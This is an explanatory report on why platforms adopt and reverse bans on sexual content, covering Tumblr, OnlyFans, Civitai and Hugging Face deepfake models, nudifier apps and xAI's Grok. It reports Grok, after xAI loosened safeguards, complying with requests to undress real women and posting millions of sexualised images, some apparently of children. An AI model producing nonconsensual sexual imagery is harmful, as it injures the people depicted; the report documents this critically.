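Mullenweg also gave reasons that had less to do with pressure from other companies. A site full of amateur pornography has to establish that everyone shown is an adult and has consented, and it may break the law if it gets this wrong. This is difficult when anyone with a phone can make pornography. He estimated that an adult social network would need at least $7 million a year for every million daily users to pay for storage, moderation, compliance and staff.

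Mullenweg had an obvious interest in blaming other companies for a rule his users hated, but he had made part of the same argument before. Gruber noted his remarks on the power of app stores in August 2019, when Automattic was still buying the site and had not yet disappointed its users. A stronger objection is that Apple's store carried apps for Twitter and Reddit, which both allowed pornography. Mullenweg guessed that they were too big for Apple to block, and that Apple had made an example of Tumblr, which had 102 million monthly visitors. Automattic never allowed everything, so his account remains a prediction of what Apple and the card companies would have done. The November change fits that prediction well enough, since Automattic restored labelled nudity, which it evidently thought those companies would tolerate, but not the explicit material it expected them to punish.

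Mullenweg hoped that someone would build a separate service to replace what Tumblr's users had lost. Pillowfort, a small blogging site popular with fan communities, LGBTQ people and makers of adult content, was already a candidate. It had a little over 100,000 users in October 2020, and in October 2026 it announced that it would close on 4 December. Tumblr has survived and allows nudity again, but Slashdot's *Automattic CEO Calls Tumblr His 'Biggest Failure' So Far* (2025) quotes Mullenweg as saying that the site still costs far more to run than it earns.

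### OnlyFans and its banks

OnlyFans had more to lose from a ban than Tumblr did. By August 2021 it had about 130 million users and 2 million creators, who had earned a total of $5 billion. Many of the creators were sex workers who had moved online when the pandemic closed other venues. The company kept 20% of what creators made. Its net revenue was $375 million in 2020, and it expected $1.2 billion in 2021 (Morris, 2021, *OnlyFans reverses course, says it won’t ban porn*).

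On Thursday 19 August, OnlyFans announced that it would prohibit sexually explicit content from 1 October. It told users that the new rules were necessary "to comply with the requirements of these financial institutions", meaning its banks and payment processors. The following Tuesday its chief executive, Tim Stokely, told the Financial Times that Bank of New York Mellon, Metro Bank and JPMorgan Chase had refused to serve the company because they feared for their reputations. Earlier that month, more than 100 members of Congress had asked the Justice Department to investigate the site over videos of children.

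On 25 August 2021, OnlyFans suspended its planned ban on explicit content. The company said the ban was "no longer required due to banking partners' assurances", according to the Associated Press' *OnlyFans reverses explicit content ban after outcry* (2021). The ban was due to start 37 days later, so it never took effect.

If OnlyFans's account is true, it dropped the ban because the banks changed their position between Thursday and Wednesday. Outside firms had imposed the ban, and once they relented OnlyFans had no reason of its own to keep it. Headlines credited the outcry. Creators began moving to a rival, JustFor.fans, some saw their subscriber numbers collapse, and the rapper Tyga promoted a new platform that promised no limits on content. The departures explain why OnlyFans wanted to drop the ban, but it had good reason to want that before any creator left, because the ban threatened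 most of its business.

That account comes almost entirely from OnlyFans. DW's *OnlyFans reverses ban on explicit content* (2021) notes that the company did not explain its new agreement with the banks and declined to answer further questions from the Associated Press. The same events would also fit a company that announced a ban and then named the banks in the press to embarrass them into giving way, or one that misjudged its creators and needed an excuse to retreat. On any of these readings, OnlyFans never treated the ban as a principle of its own. Creators noticed that it had "suspended" the plan rather than scrapped it, and one of them, Lacy Lennon, asked, "How do we know it won't happen again?"

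### Political advertisements and election claims

Twitter's ban on political advertising was closer to a free choice. Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, announced it on 30 October 2019, arguing that politicians should earn their reach and not buy it, and the rule took effect on 22 November. The ban cost Twitter little, since it had taken less than $3 million from political advertisers in the 2018 midterm elections. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and many large advertisers stopped spending there. On 3 January 2023, Twitter relaxed its limits on advertisements about causes in the United States and said it would soon permit more political advertising, in line with television. On 29 August, the company, by then renamed X, began allowing advertisements from American candidates and parties, citing its commitment to free expression. The ban on campaign advertisements had lasted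 about three years and nine months. Musk had said in July that advertising revenue was down by about half, so X also had a financial reason to end the ban.

On 9 December 2020, the day after the deadline for states to settle disputes over their results, YouTube began removing videos that falsely claimed fraud had changed the result of the 2020 US presidential election. It ended the policy on 2 June 2023, just under two and a half years later, with the next presidential campaign under way. YouTube said it had removed tens of thousands of videos, and that this curbed some misinformation but might also curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. Its owner had not changed and no supplier had threatened it. It kept its rules against misleading people about when and how to vote. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that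 creators whose channels YouTube had terminated for repeatedly breaking the retired election rules would have a chance to return.

### What the reversed bans had in common

All four bans covered mostly lawful material that people were willing to defend in public. On Tumblr, the defenders included transgender users who had posted photographs of their transitions and artists who had no comparable audience elsewhere. *The demise of #NSFW* (Sybert, 2021) examined 238 Tumblr posts and found users disputing the owners' right to govern the site. New York City's Commission on Human Rights claimed that the ban had disproportionately affected LGBTQ users, and in a January 2022 settlement Tumblr agreed to revise its appeals process and review closed cases. The American Civil Liberties Union's campaign manager for trans justice spoke up for sex workers on OnlyFans. Republican politicians attacked YouTube's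 rule as censorship, and President Trump's campaign had objected to Twitter's. By contrast, hardly anyone publicly defends putting a woman's face on a pornographic performer without her consent.

Lost business explains the reversals less consistently. It fits OnlyFans best, because the ban would have removed the product that most of its customers paid for. Tumblr lost visitors quickly but waited almost four years to relax its ban, and then only partly, which suggests that lost business alone does not end a ban while powerful suppliers still want it. Twitter gave up little money in 2019, and the loss became significant only when the company later ran into trouble. There is no good evidence that YouTube's rule noticeably reduced its revenue, though it did bring political hostility.

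Two of the reversals, at Tumblr and Twitter, followed a change of owner. The executives who had announced the bans were no longer in charge when the companies loosened them, and their successors could abandon the policy without having to explain a change of mind.

However, a ban can last even when people publicly defend the banned content. Facebook and YouTube heavily restricted lawful nudity long before Tumblr did, and they have kept their rules despite similar complaints from artists and civil liberties groups. Neither company built its audience on pornography, so keeping the rules does not turn away people who came for it.

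## What happened when model-hosting sites banned deepfake tools?

Unlike Facebook and YouTube, Civitai had attracted part of its audience with material it later banned. It allowed models of real people for about two and a half years before prohibiting them in May 2025. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to another site.

A site cannot recall a deepfake tool once people have downloaded it, as Wagner and Cetinic (2025) point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. Unlike a surviving copy of a deleted image, a downloaded adapter can make any number of new pictures, in any pose or setting, on a home computer where no moderator sees them. Users had downloaded the average "Celebrity" model on Civitai about 430 times by December 2024, according to figures collected by Hawkins and colleagues. Some of those downloads will be repeats, and a few very popular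 models raise the average, but deleting a model from Civitai clearly leaves many copies on users' computers. A ban can still make the tools harder for newcomers to find and end the rewards for making more.

GitHub, where programmers publish and copy each other's code, had the same problem in 2019. The maker of DeepNude, the "undressing" app that Discord would not let people sell, withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but other people posted versions of the code on GitHub. GitHub removed some of them under its general rule against obscene material, and later adopted a rule specifically against projects designed to make nonconsensual intimate imagery.

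### How Civitai tightened its rules

Civitai opened in November 2022. Two years later it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Its early policy restricted sexual pictures of real people but not AI models of them. People could ask the site to remove a model of themselves, but they first had to find out that it existed. The site also encouraged the people who made these models. Wagner and Cetinic describe a leaderboard for "celebrity" creators, and users could tip them in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost $1 per 1,000.

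Civitai did enforce some limits on models. Hawkins and colleagues found none designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors. Civitai's policy also prohibited such pictures, and the company had promised the child-safety group Thorn that it would guard against them.

In the autumn of 2023, Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users describe a model or image they want and offer Buzz for the best entry. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and that at least one was for a private person with no significant online presence. Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer who was the subject of a request, told the reporters that she did not know what she could do about it.

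The company began to tighten its rules in August 2024, when it prohibited requests for depictions of real people. It still allowed models that produced them. A user could no longer offer Buzz for an adapter trained to depict an actress, but someone else could still make one unasked, upload it and collect tips.

In April 2025 Civitai stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. It also banned several kinds of fetish material, along with depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and guns pointed at people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from payment processors. Civitai told users that "some things have to change in order to continue operating".

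Despite these concessions, Civitai announced in May that it would "pause" card payments from Friday 23 May, after which users could not buy Buzz or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also said it would remove every model designed to produce the likeness of a real person. Civitai widened its ban in three steps over nine months, whereas Tumblr relaxed its rules after four years.

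404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai attributed the May ban partly to new AI regulation in the United States and Europe. Wagner and Cetinic note that the company presented the decision mainly as compliance and said little about the ethics. But the laws at the time mostly covered images. Two months later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing the tools. The ban was therefore legally voluntary, though Civitai adopted it under heavy pressure.

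The direct income from this material was small. Tips for all the "Celebrity" models came to about $1,500. The payments that Ghosh and colleagues could trace for requests of every kind, most of which didn't involve real people, came to about $27,000 over fifteen months. Neither figure includes private payments or the memberships that these models may have helped to sell. But Civitai's whole business depended on card payments, so the processors could threaten far more revenue than the models of real people brought in directly.

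### What three studies counted before the ban

Three groups of researchers measured Civitai's trade in real people's likenesses. Their data all end before May 2025, so they cover only what the site hosted under its earlier, looser rules.

| Study | Material examined | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" | December 2024 | 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads |
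| Wagner and Cetinic | 221,304 adapters | 19 January 2025 | 33,804 adapters (15%) flagged as real people |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 4,847 paid requests | 30 January 2025 | 323 requests for real people, 24 of them explicit |

The two counts of models are close although they rely on different labels. Hawkins and colleagues used a tag chosen by uploaders, while Wagner and Cetinic used a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's data about each model. Both counts miss adapters with no label, so the true total was probably higher. Before the later ban, Civitai's own records already marked more than 33,000 adapters as depicting real people, so the company did not need to examine files one by one to find most of those it had promised to remove.

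To learn who the adapters depicted, Wagner and Cetinic cleaned up the file names and asked three language models to identify each person. They kept an identification only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. That left 8,243 different people, most commonly actors. Language models can only recognise people with some public record, so this method would miss a classmate or a former partner. Hawkins and colleagues did find less famous subjects. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags linking them to Instagram, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women.

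A fairly small group of 2,804 users had posted all the "Celebrity" models in the data collected by Hawkins and colleagues. About half had posted only one model, while one user had posted 975. Closing a few dozen accounts might therefore have removed much of the supply without requiring Civitai to judge each file.

Neither count measures how often people used the models to make sexual images. Uploaders had tagged about 15% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 77 of them "nude". These tags are weak evidence of use, because the site's rule gave uploaders a reason to stay vague. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images with the models, but they found descriptions suggesting that some were meant for sexual images. According to one description, the maker had trained the model on explicit pictures.

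Ghosh and colleagues studied the demand for new models and images by collecting the public requests posted from 15 October 2023 onwards. They classed a request as explicit if Civitai had rated any of its example images R or above. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to flag possible requests for real people, and a human annotator checked each flagged request. GPT-4.1 refused to process the most explicit images, so it assessed the explicit requests from their titles and descriptions alone. It could have missed a request that included a real woman's photograph but didn't name her in the text, so the figure of 24 is probably too low.

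In a notice on some requests for a real person's likeness, Civitai said that it allowed only "worksafe" images and non-commercial use, and gave the person depicted a way to ask for the request's removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the worksafe requests for real people but on only 58.3% of the explicit ones, which were the most likely to break the rule.

The second percentage is 14 of 24 requests, so a few cases could change it noticeably. An R rating can also mean graphic violence, so some of the 24 may not have been sexual. Even where Civitai displayed the notice, it was a weak remedy, because Civitai should have removed any page that requested sexual images of a real woman instead of leaving it up with a rule against them.

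Four requesters claimed that the person they wanted depicted was themselves or their spouse. One said that the example pictures showed his wife, but only after other users had objected. Civitai had no procedure for her to confirm this.

### Whether Civitai has kept to the ban

There is no report that Civitai has repealed or narrowed its May 2025 ban, which has formally been in place for about eighteen months. Enforcement is harder to judge because nobody appears to have repeated the three counts since. A recount would be straightforward because Ghosh and colleagues published their code, partly so that others could use their results as a baseline.

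The best recent evidence comes from their paper, which reports that both worksafe and explicit requests for real people were still on Civitai at the time of writing, although the site had prohibited such requests in August 2024. They also found that requests continued after the ban in data they collected up to January 2025. The ban on requests was therefore enforced for about five months at most.

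The later failure was worse if Civitai was still accepting new requests of the kind it had banned than if it had only neglected to clear old ones, as Gfycat did in 2018. Ghosh and colleagues do not say when users posted the surviving requests. The requests also don't show whether Civitai removed the models, which was the larger part of its May 2025 promise. Most of the models had probably been removed, since Transformer and 404 Media both described them as banned from Civitai and looked for them elsewhere.

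Removing every adapter that depicts a real person would still leave other deepfake tools on the site. In January 2025, one of Civitai's 30 most popular adapters had a name that advertised "nudifying", and users had downloaded it about 363,000 times. It depicted no particular person, so a rule against real people's likenesses would not obviously cover it.

### Tensor.Art and the archive

In July 2025 Tensor.Art, Civitai's nearest rival for sharing models and generating images, announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of real celebrities, again because of payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described the makers of such models as running out of easy places to put them. Tensor.Art had less of an advantage in attracting users who had left Civitai than one would expect, because both companies needed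 to take card payments. It is unclear whether Tensor.Art has since lifted the restrictions, so their duration is unknown.

More of the banned material ended up on Hugging Face, though not by the company's choice. Civitai users began organising an archive on Discord early in May 2025, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would have to change. They sped up after Civitai announced that it would remove models of real people and gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it did so. By July, Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of these models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Someone also built a public search tool for the archive, so users could find a model without knowing which account held it.

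This displacement is larger than any recorded after the 2018 bans, and the notice period contributed to it. A company has decent reasons to give notice, since some uploaders may have had consent or may want their work back. But notice also gives everyone else time to copy the files, and the copies work as well as the originals.

The 5,000 models equalled about 15% of the number that Civitai's data had flagged in January. The rest may be on private computers, on smaller sites or in closed groups, and some have probably disappeared. It is also unclear how many people downloaded the re-uploaded models. On Civitai, the originals were easy to browse and came with ratings and sample pictures. If far fewer people downloaded the re-uploaded copies, the ban reduced the models' use even though it failed to destroy them. When the ban was announced, 404 Media judged that it would hamper the making of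 nonconsensual pornography "at least temporarily".

### What Hugging Face did about it

Hugging Face's content policy already covered these models. It prohibited sexual content made "without explicit consent" and, more broadly, any content published without the consent of the people represented. Until May 2025, it was stricter than Civitai's policy. Hawkins and colleagues examined 5,158 of the more popular image models on Hugging Face in late 2024 and found that 197, or about 4%, depicted real people. On Civitai, 1,884 of 10,191 did, or about 18%. The stricter rule may have discouraged some uploaders, but Hugging Face was a general repository without a celebrity tag or leaderboard, and people looking for such models had reason to go to Civitai instead.

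The archived models were still on Hugging Face more than a week after 404 Media's report. Transformer found dozens with file names that advertised pornography of female celebrities, and one that produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. That model had been on the site for almost five months, so it predated Civitai's ban, and users moving models from Civitai after the ban cannot explain everything Hugging Face was hosting. A few accounts had uploaded much of the collection, and the owner of one mentioned the archive project in their profile.

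Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025 the company had removed only some of them and had not banned the most prolific uploaders. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said staff were "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and invited people to report more. She did not answer when asked whether the company looked for such models itself. A year earlier, Hugging Face executives had written in Teen Vogue that nonconsensual deepfake pornography was a "massively harmful practice" that had to end.

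The site's failure to act against the uploaders is the hardest part to excuse. Reporters had given it the files' addresses, and the files were in folders full of similar ones, so it did not face the difficult task of finding one adapter among more than a million models.

The company has since handled another kind of model in much the same way. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in November 2026 the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others in place.

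### From adapters to one-click apps

By 2026 people no longer needed an adapter to undress someone in a picture. An image-editing model can work from a single photograph, and Hugging Face hosts many such models in "Spaces", which are apps that run in a web browser. The app doesn't have to include the victim's name or likeness before a user uploads her photograph, so a ban on models of real people, like Civitai's, would not cover it.

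Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, tested these apps for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% had any check on the output, and none checked the user's instructions or photographs. Bouchaud and Semenzin then gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and one plain instruction to make her topless. Seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

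A language model can misread code, and a safeguard might be in the underlying model rather than the app. The second test makes that explanation unlikely for the leading editors, although nine is a small sample.

To see what people wanted from such apps, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them as sexual. The apps recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable public figure, whereas Civitai's adapters had mostly depicted celebrities. The researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real.

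Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a minimum, because apps that openly offer nudity would attract more such requests. It could also be too high, because a user who got an error message might reword the request, try again and be counted more than once. People with innocent edits can also use Gemini or ChatGPT, so an unusual number of those who try an unknown app on Hugging Face may have been turned away by the large companies. The exact share matters less to victims than the fact that, in one week, hundreds of people made requests of a kind that most of the popular editors would have fulfilled.

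Politicians reacted within days. Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). In the United States, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July. In her letter, released by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asks how many such apps the company has identified and removed, and cites its reported reply to WIRED. Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and said it was working on it, but maintained that it could not technically filter instructions or scan results across the whole platform.

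AI Forensics answered that objection with a prototype. In a 5 August update to the web page for its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), it said it had built a program that tests whether an app can produce such images, and that the program had automatically identified Spaces that could. Both sides may be right, because they are describing different tasks. Hugging Face would have to inspect millions of pictures to filter everything its users make, including pictures from apps whose code other people control. Testing an app before or soon after it goes public is a much smaller job, and it would be enough to enforce a ban on the tool.

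The European Union's ban on "nudifier" systems is due to apply from 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems designed to make nonconsensual intimate imagery and those without reasonable safeguards against it. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as targeting the companies that develop these systems and the people who misuse them. Hugging Face mostly hosts systems developed by others, so its own content policy may remain the main rule against keeping nudifiers on the site.

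## How did xAI and OpenAI treat their own limits on sexual content?

Civitai and Hugging Face distribute tools that other people make. A chatbot company generates the text or pictures itself, so it can refuse a request before anything harmful exists. Two such companies reconsidered their limits on sexual content in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI relaxed its controls, and around New Year its chatbot, Grok, posted well over a million sexualised pictures on X, many of them altered photographs of real women. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults, postponed the change twice and then shelved it.

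xAI loosened its controls on erotic chat and also let Grok undress real people in images, whereas OpenAI only ever proposed to allow erotic chat. The usual objections to erotic chat are that children might gain access or that adults might become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, but a sexual image of a real woman made without her consent harms her however old or stable the user is. Sexual images of children are illegal, so a rule against them is not a voluntary ban, although some of the figures for Grok include them.

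### How xAI relaxed its controls in 2025

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the fullest account of xAI's change of course. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Neither company answered their detailed questions.

In this account, Musk returned to xAI after leaving his government post in May 2025 and pressed staff to make Grok more popular. ChatGPT regularly topped the app store rankings, while Grok was dozens of places lower. Musk promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. Weeks after his return, xAI released Ani, an animated companion in a short black dress. Its instructions were to be jealous, expect the user's complete devotion and be sexually forward.

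xAI also changed how it trained its models. It had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer it had dropped that precaution, according to two of the former employees. A member of the audio team described regularly training Grok on sexually explicit conversations. In the spring, the company had asked the staff who label training data to sign a waiver accepting that such content might traumatise them. In August it added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual output, as TechSpot reported.

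Most of this concerned chat between an adult and an invented character, which xAI openly offered. But there is also evidence that Grok made sexualized images of real people. A worker on the image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone were common from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one person's recollection, but users were also complaining publicly that Grok would undress women in photographs, and one post on X in June drew more than 27 million views. Two of the Post's sources said that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also found it hard to work out whom to tell at xAI. For most of the year, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

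### What xAI's written rule said

xAI had a rule against some of this throughout. It appears in the company's acceptable use policy, the document in which an AI developer lists what customers may not do with its models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of such documents, contrasts them with model cards, which list uses that the developer did not intend but have no legal force. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in effect from 2 January of that year, told customers not to use Grok for "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner".

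SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since 14 August, keeps those words. (Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.) The policy is stricter on paper, because it now also bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering anyone's likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context.

The addition filled a gap, because a picture of a woman in a bikini is not obviously pornographic, even if she was fully clothed in the original photograph. Many of the pictures Grok made around New Year may therefore have complied with the wording of the 2025 rule, although that rule also forbade violating a person's privacy. Others were explicit enough to break it on any reading.

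The policy also restricts what customers may ask for, but doesn't commit xAI to making Grok refuse. xAI could let Grok make a forbidden picture and still say it enforced its policy, as long as it punished the person who asked. X took roughly this position in the first days of January, when a spokesperson warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it.

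The ban on pornographic likenesses, set out in a January 2025 policy, was enforced for about five months or about a year, depending on which evidence of a lapse one accepts. Complaints in June 2025 support the shorter estimate, but they do not establish how explicit the pictures were. The longer estimate is safer because several groups had systematically examined the output by January 2026.

### The pictures on X

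On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, according to The Independent. Anyone could reply to a photograph on X with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered version publicly, where the person shown might see it. Interest in the feature surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, published in The New York Times, that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts. It posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many. They took the totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

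To estimate how many were sexual, the Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted between 1 and 7 January. One identified images of women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. The Times's deliberately cautious estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million sexual images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, with the help of an AI tool. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's resulting estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images for the whole period. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, or about 23,000 when scaled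 up to the whole period.

Sampling error explains very little of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. With a random sample of 20,000 images, the margin of error on CCDH's total is only about 30,000. The margin is proportionally wider for images of children, because the sample included only 101 of them. Even if the tool judged every age correctly, the true figure could be between 19,000 and 28,000. The two extra days in CCDH's period also explain little of the gap, since they added only about 200,000 images of all kinds. Applying CCDH's 65% to the Times's 4.4 million would still give almost 2.9 million.

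Most of the difference must come from what each group counted. The Times counted only women. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH also included men and children, and its definition covered any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, so Musk's own bikini picture would have qualified.

Musk evidently did not mind that picture, but the estimates do not distinguish pictures like it from nonconsensual ones. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell an altered photograph of a real woman from a picture of an invented person. The Times's models also judged finished images, which do not show whether the person in them agreed. The 1.8 million and 3 million are therefore counts of sexualised pictures, and the number that were nonconsensual is unknown.

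AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) had more direct evidence of what users asked for, because the nonprofit collected 50,000 user requests as well as more than 20,000 images. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, a share between the other two estimates, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Even the requests seldom show whether the person pictured consented, since "put her in a bikini" could come from a stranger or from a friend sharing a joke.

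The episode would be minor only if a tiny share of the pictures showed real women who had not agreed. Even a tenth of the Times's cautious count would be 180,000 pictures in nine days. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, took years to collect the 43,000 videos it held at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough, because a video takes more work than a picture and may do more harm.

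### The January limits

X restricted Grok in two steps. It first limited image generation and editing to paying users, on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). The number of images fell sharply. Critics objected that xAI was now charging for the abuse, and subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images.

The more substantial change came on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's announcement. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users. It also said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The editing restriction could count as a voluntary ban, at least in places with no law on the subject, but the restriction on generating pictures covered only what was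 already illegal.

By then X was under pressure from many governments. Indonesia had blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on the 11th. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on the 12th, and California's attorney general announced another on the day of the new limits. He then told xAI in a letter that it was breaking several state laws and had five days to report what it was doing about them (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). On 23 January, the North Carolina Department of Justice announced that 35 attorneys general had demanded that xAI stop making such images and take down the existing ones.

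Apple and Google, by contrast, left both X and Grok in their app stores. Engadget noted that the stores' policies prohibit apps like these, that both companies had removed similar "nudifying" apps by other developers, and that 28 women's groups had asked them to act. Apple had treated Tumblr more harshly in 2018. This episode makes Matt Mullenweg's guess that Twitter was too big for Apple to block seem more plausible, though neither company explained its decision.

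The new limits worked only partly, and only on X. The Times found that in the following week Grok mostly ignored requests on X to put women in bikinis, but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. The Post's reporters found that American users could still make pictures of real people in revealing clothes in the app, although xAI had promised to block such pictures there wherever they were illegal. CCDH found that 29% of the images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

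### From June to the state lawsuits

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published the first detailed official findings on 11 June 2026. His office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) concludes that the companies launched the image tool without proper safeguards and broke federal privacy law. xAI accepted some of his recommendations, but he considered the violation ongoing, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that he lacks effective powers to enforce the law and used the occasion to ask for them.

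In the same week, WIRED found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of an American politician, on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed the finding, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) added that xAI deleted the pages once WIRED had identified them. Pornhub, Gfycat and Hugging Face had also removed material after a reporter pointed to it. The finding shows that xAI was hosting such images five months after its promise, but not when Grok made them, so it is better evidence that xAI failed to remove old images than that Grok was still failing to refuse requests for new ones.

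xAI preferred to blame its customers. In July it sued a man whom it accused of using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. A lawsuit of this kind does enforce the acceptable use policy, and it may deter others. But it comes after the picture exists, and a developer can seldom sue more than a handful of people.

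On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by American states over Grok's images, both under consumer protection law. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) sets out the claims, which no court has yet tested. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to push a "lagging product", and that Grok's published instructions included an instruction to "assume good intent". It also alleges that X falsely or misleadingly claimed in January to have fixed the problem, when people could still make the images through the app and website. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and an order against further violations.

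*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's long reply. The company said that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked hard to get past its safeguards, and that it had "acted promptly to tighten" them. It added that Grok's protections are meant to block every request for explicit pictures of children or of real people. That may describe Grok's present design, but it fits the first days of January less well, when users were getting such pictures with one-line public requests.

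Virginia's argument about the January statements could apply to other companies, because a state can punish a company for falsely claiming to have a safeguard even if no law requires that safeguard. The Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument against Pornhub's owner in 2025. If this argument succeeds, developers that announce a voluntary ban but don't enforce it will face some legal risk, though they could also avoid that risk by promising less.

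### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI had long trained its models to avoid sexual content. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer he was proud that the company had not put a "sex bot avatar" into ChatGPT. He said such features would increase growth or revenue but conflict with the company's long-term goals, and admitted that "sometimes we do get tempted". Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the two statements together.

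Altman defended the plan on the grounds of adult freedom and compared it to how cinemas treat R-rated films. He said OpenAI would still prohibit content that harms other people. The plan covered conversations and would not have let customers undress someone in a photograph. Its critics included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the investor Mark Cuban, who doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and expected parents to stop their children from using ChatGPT.

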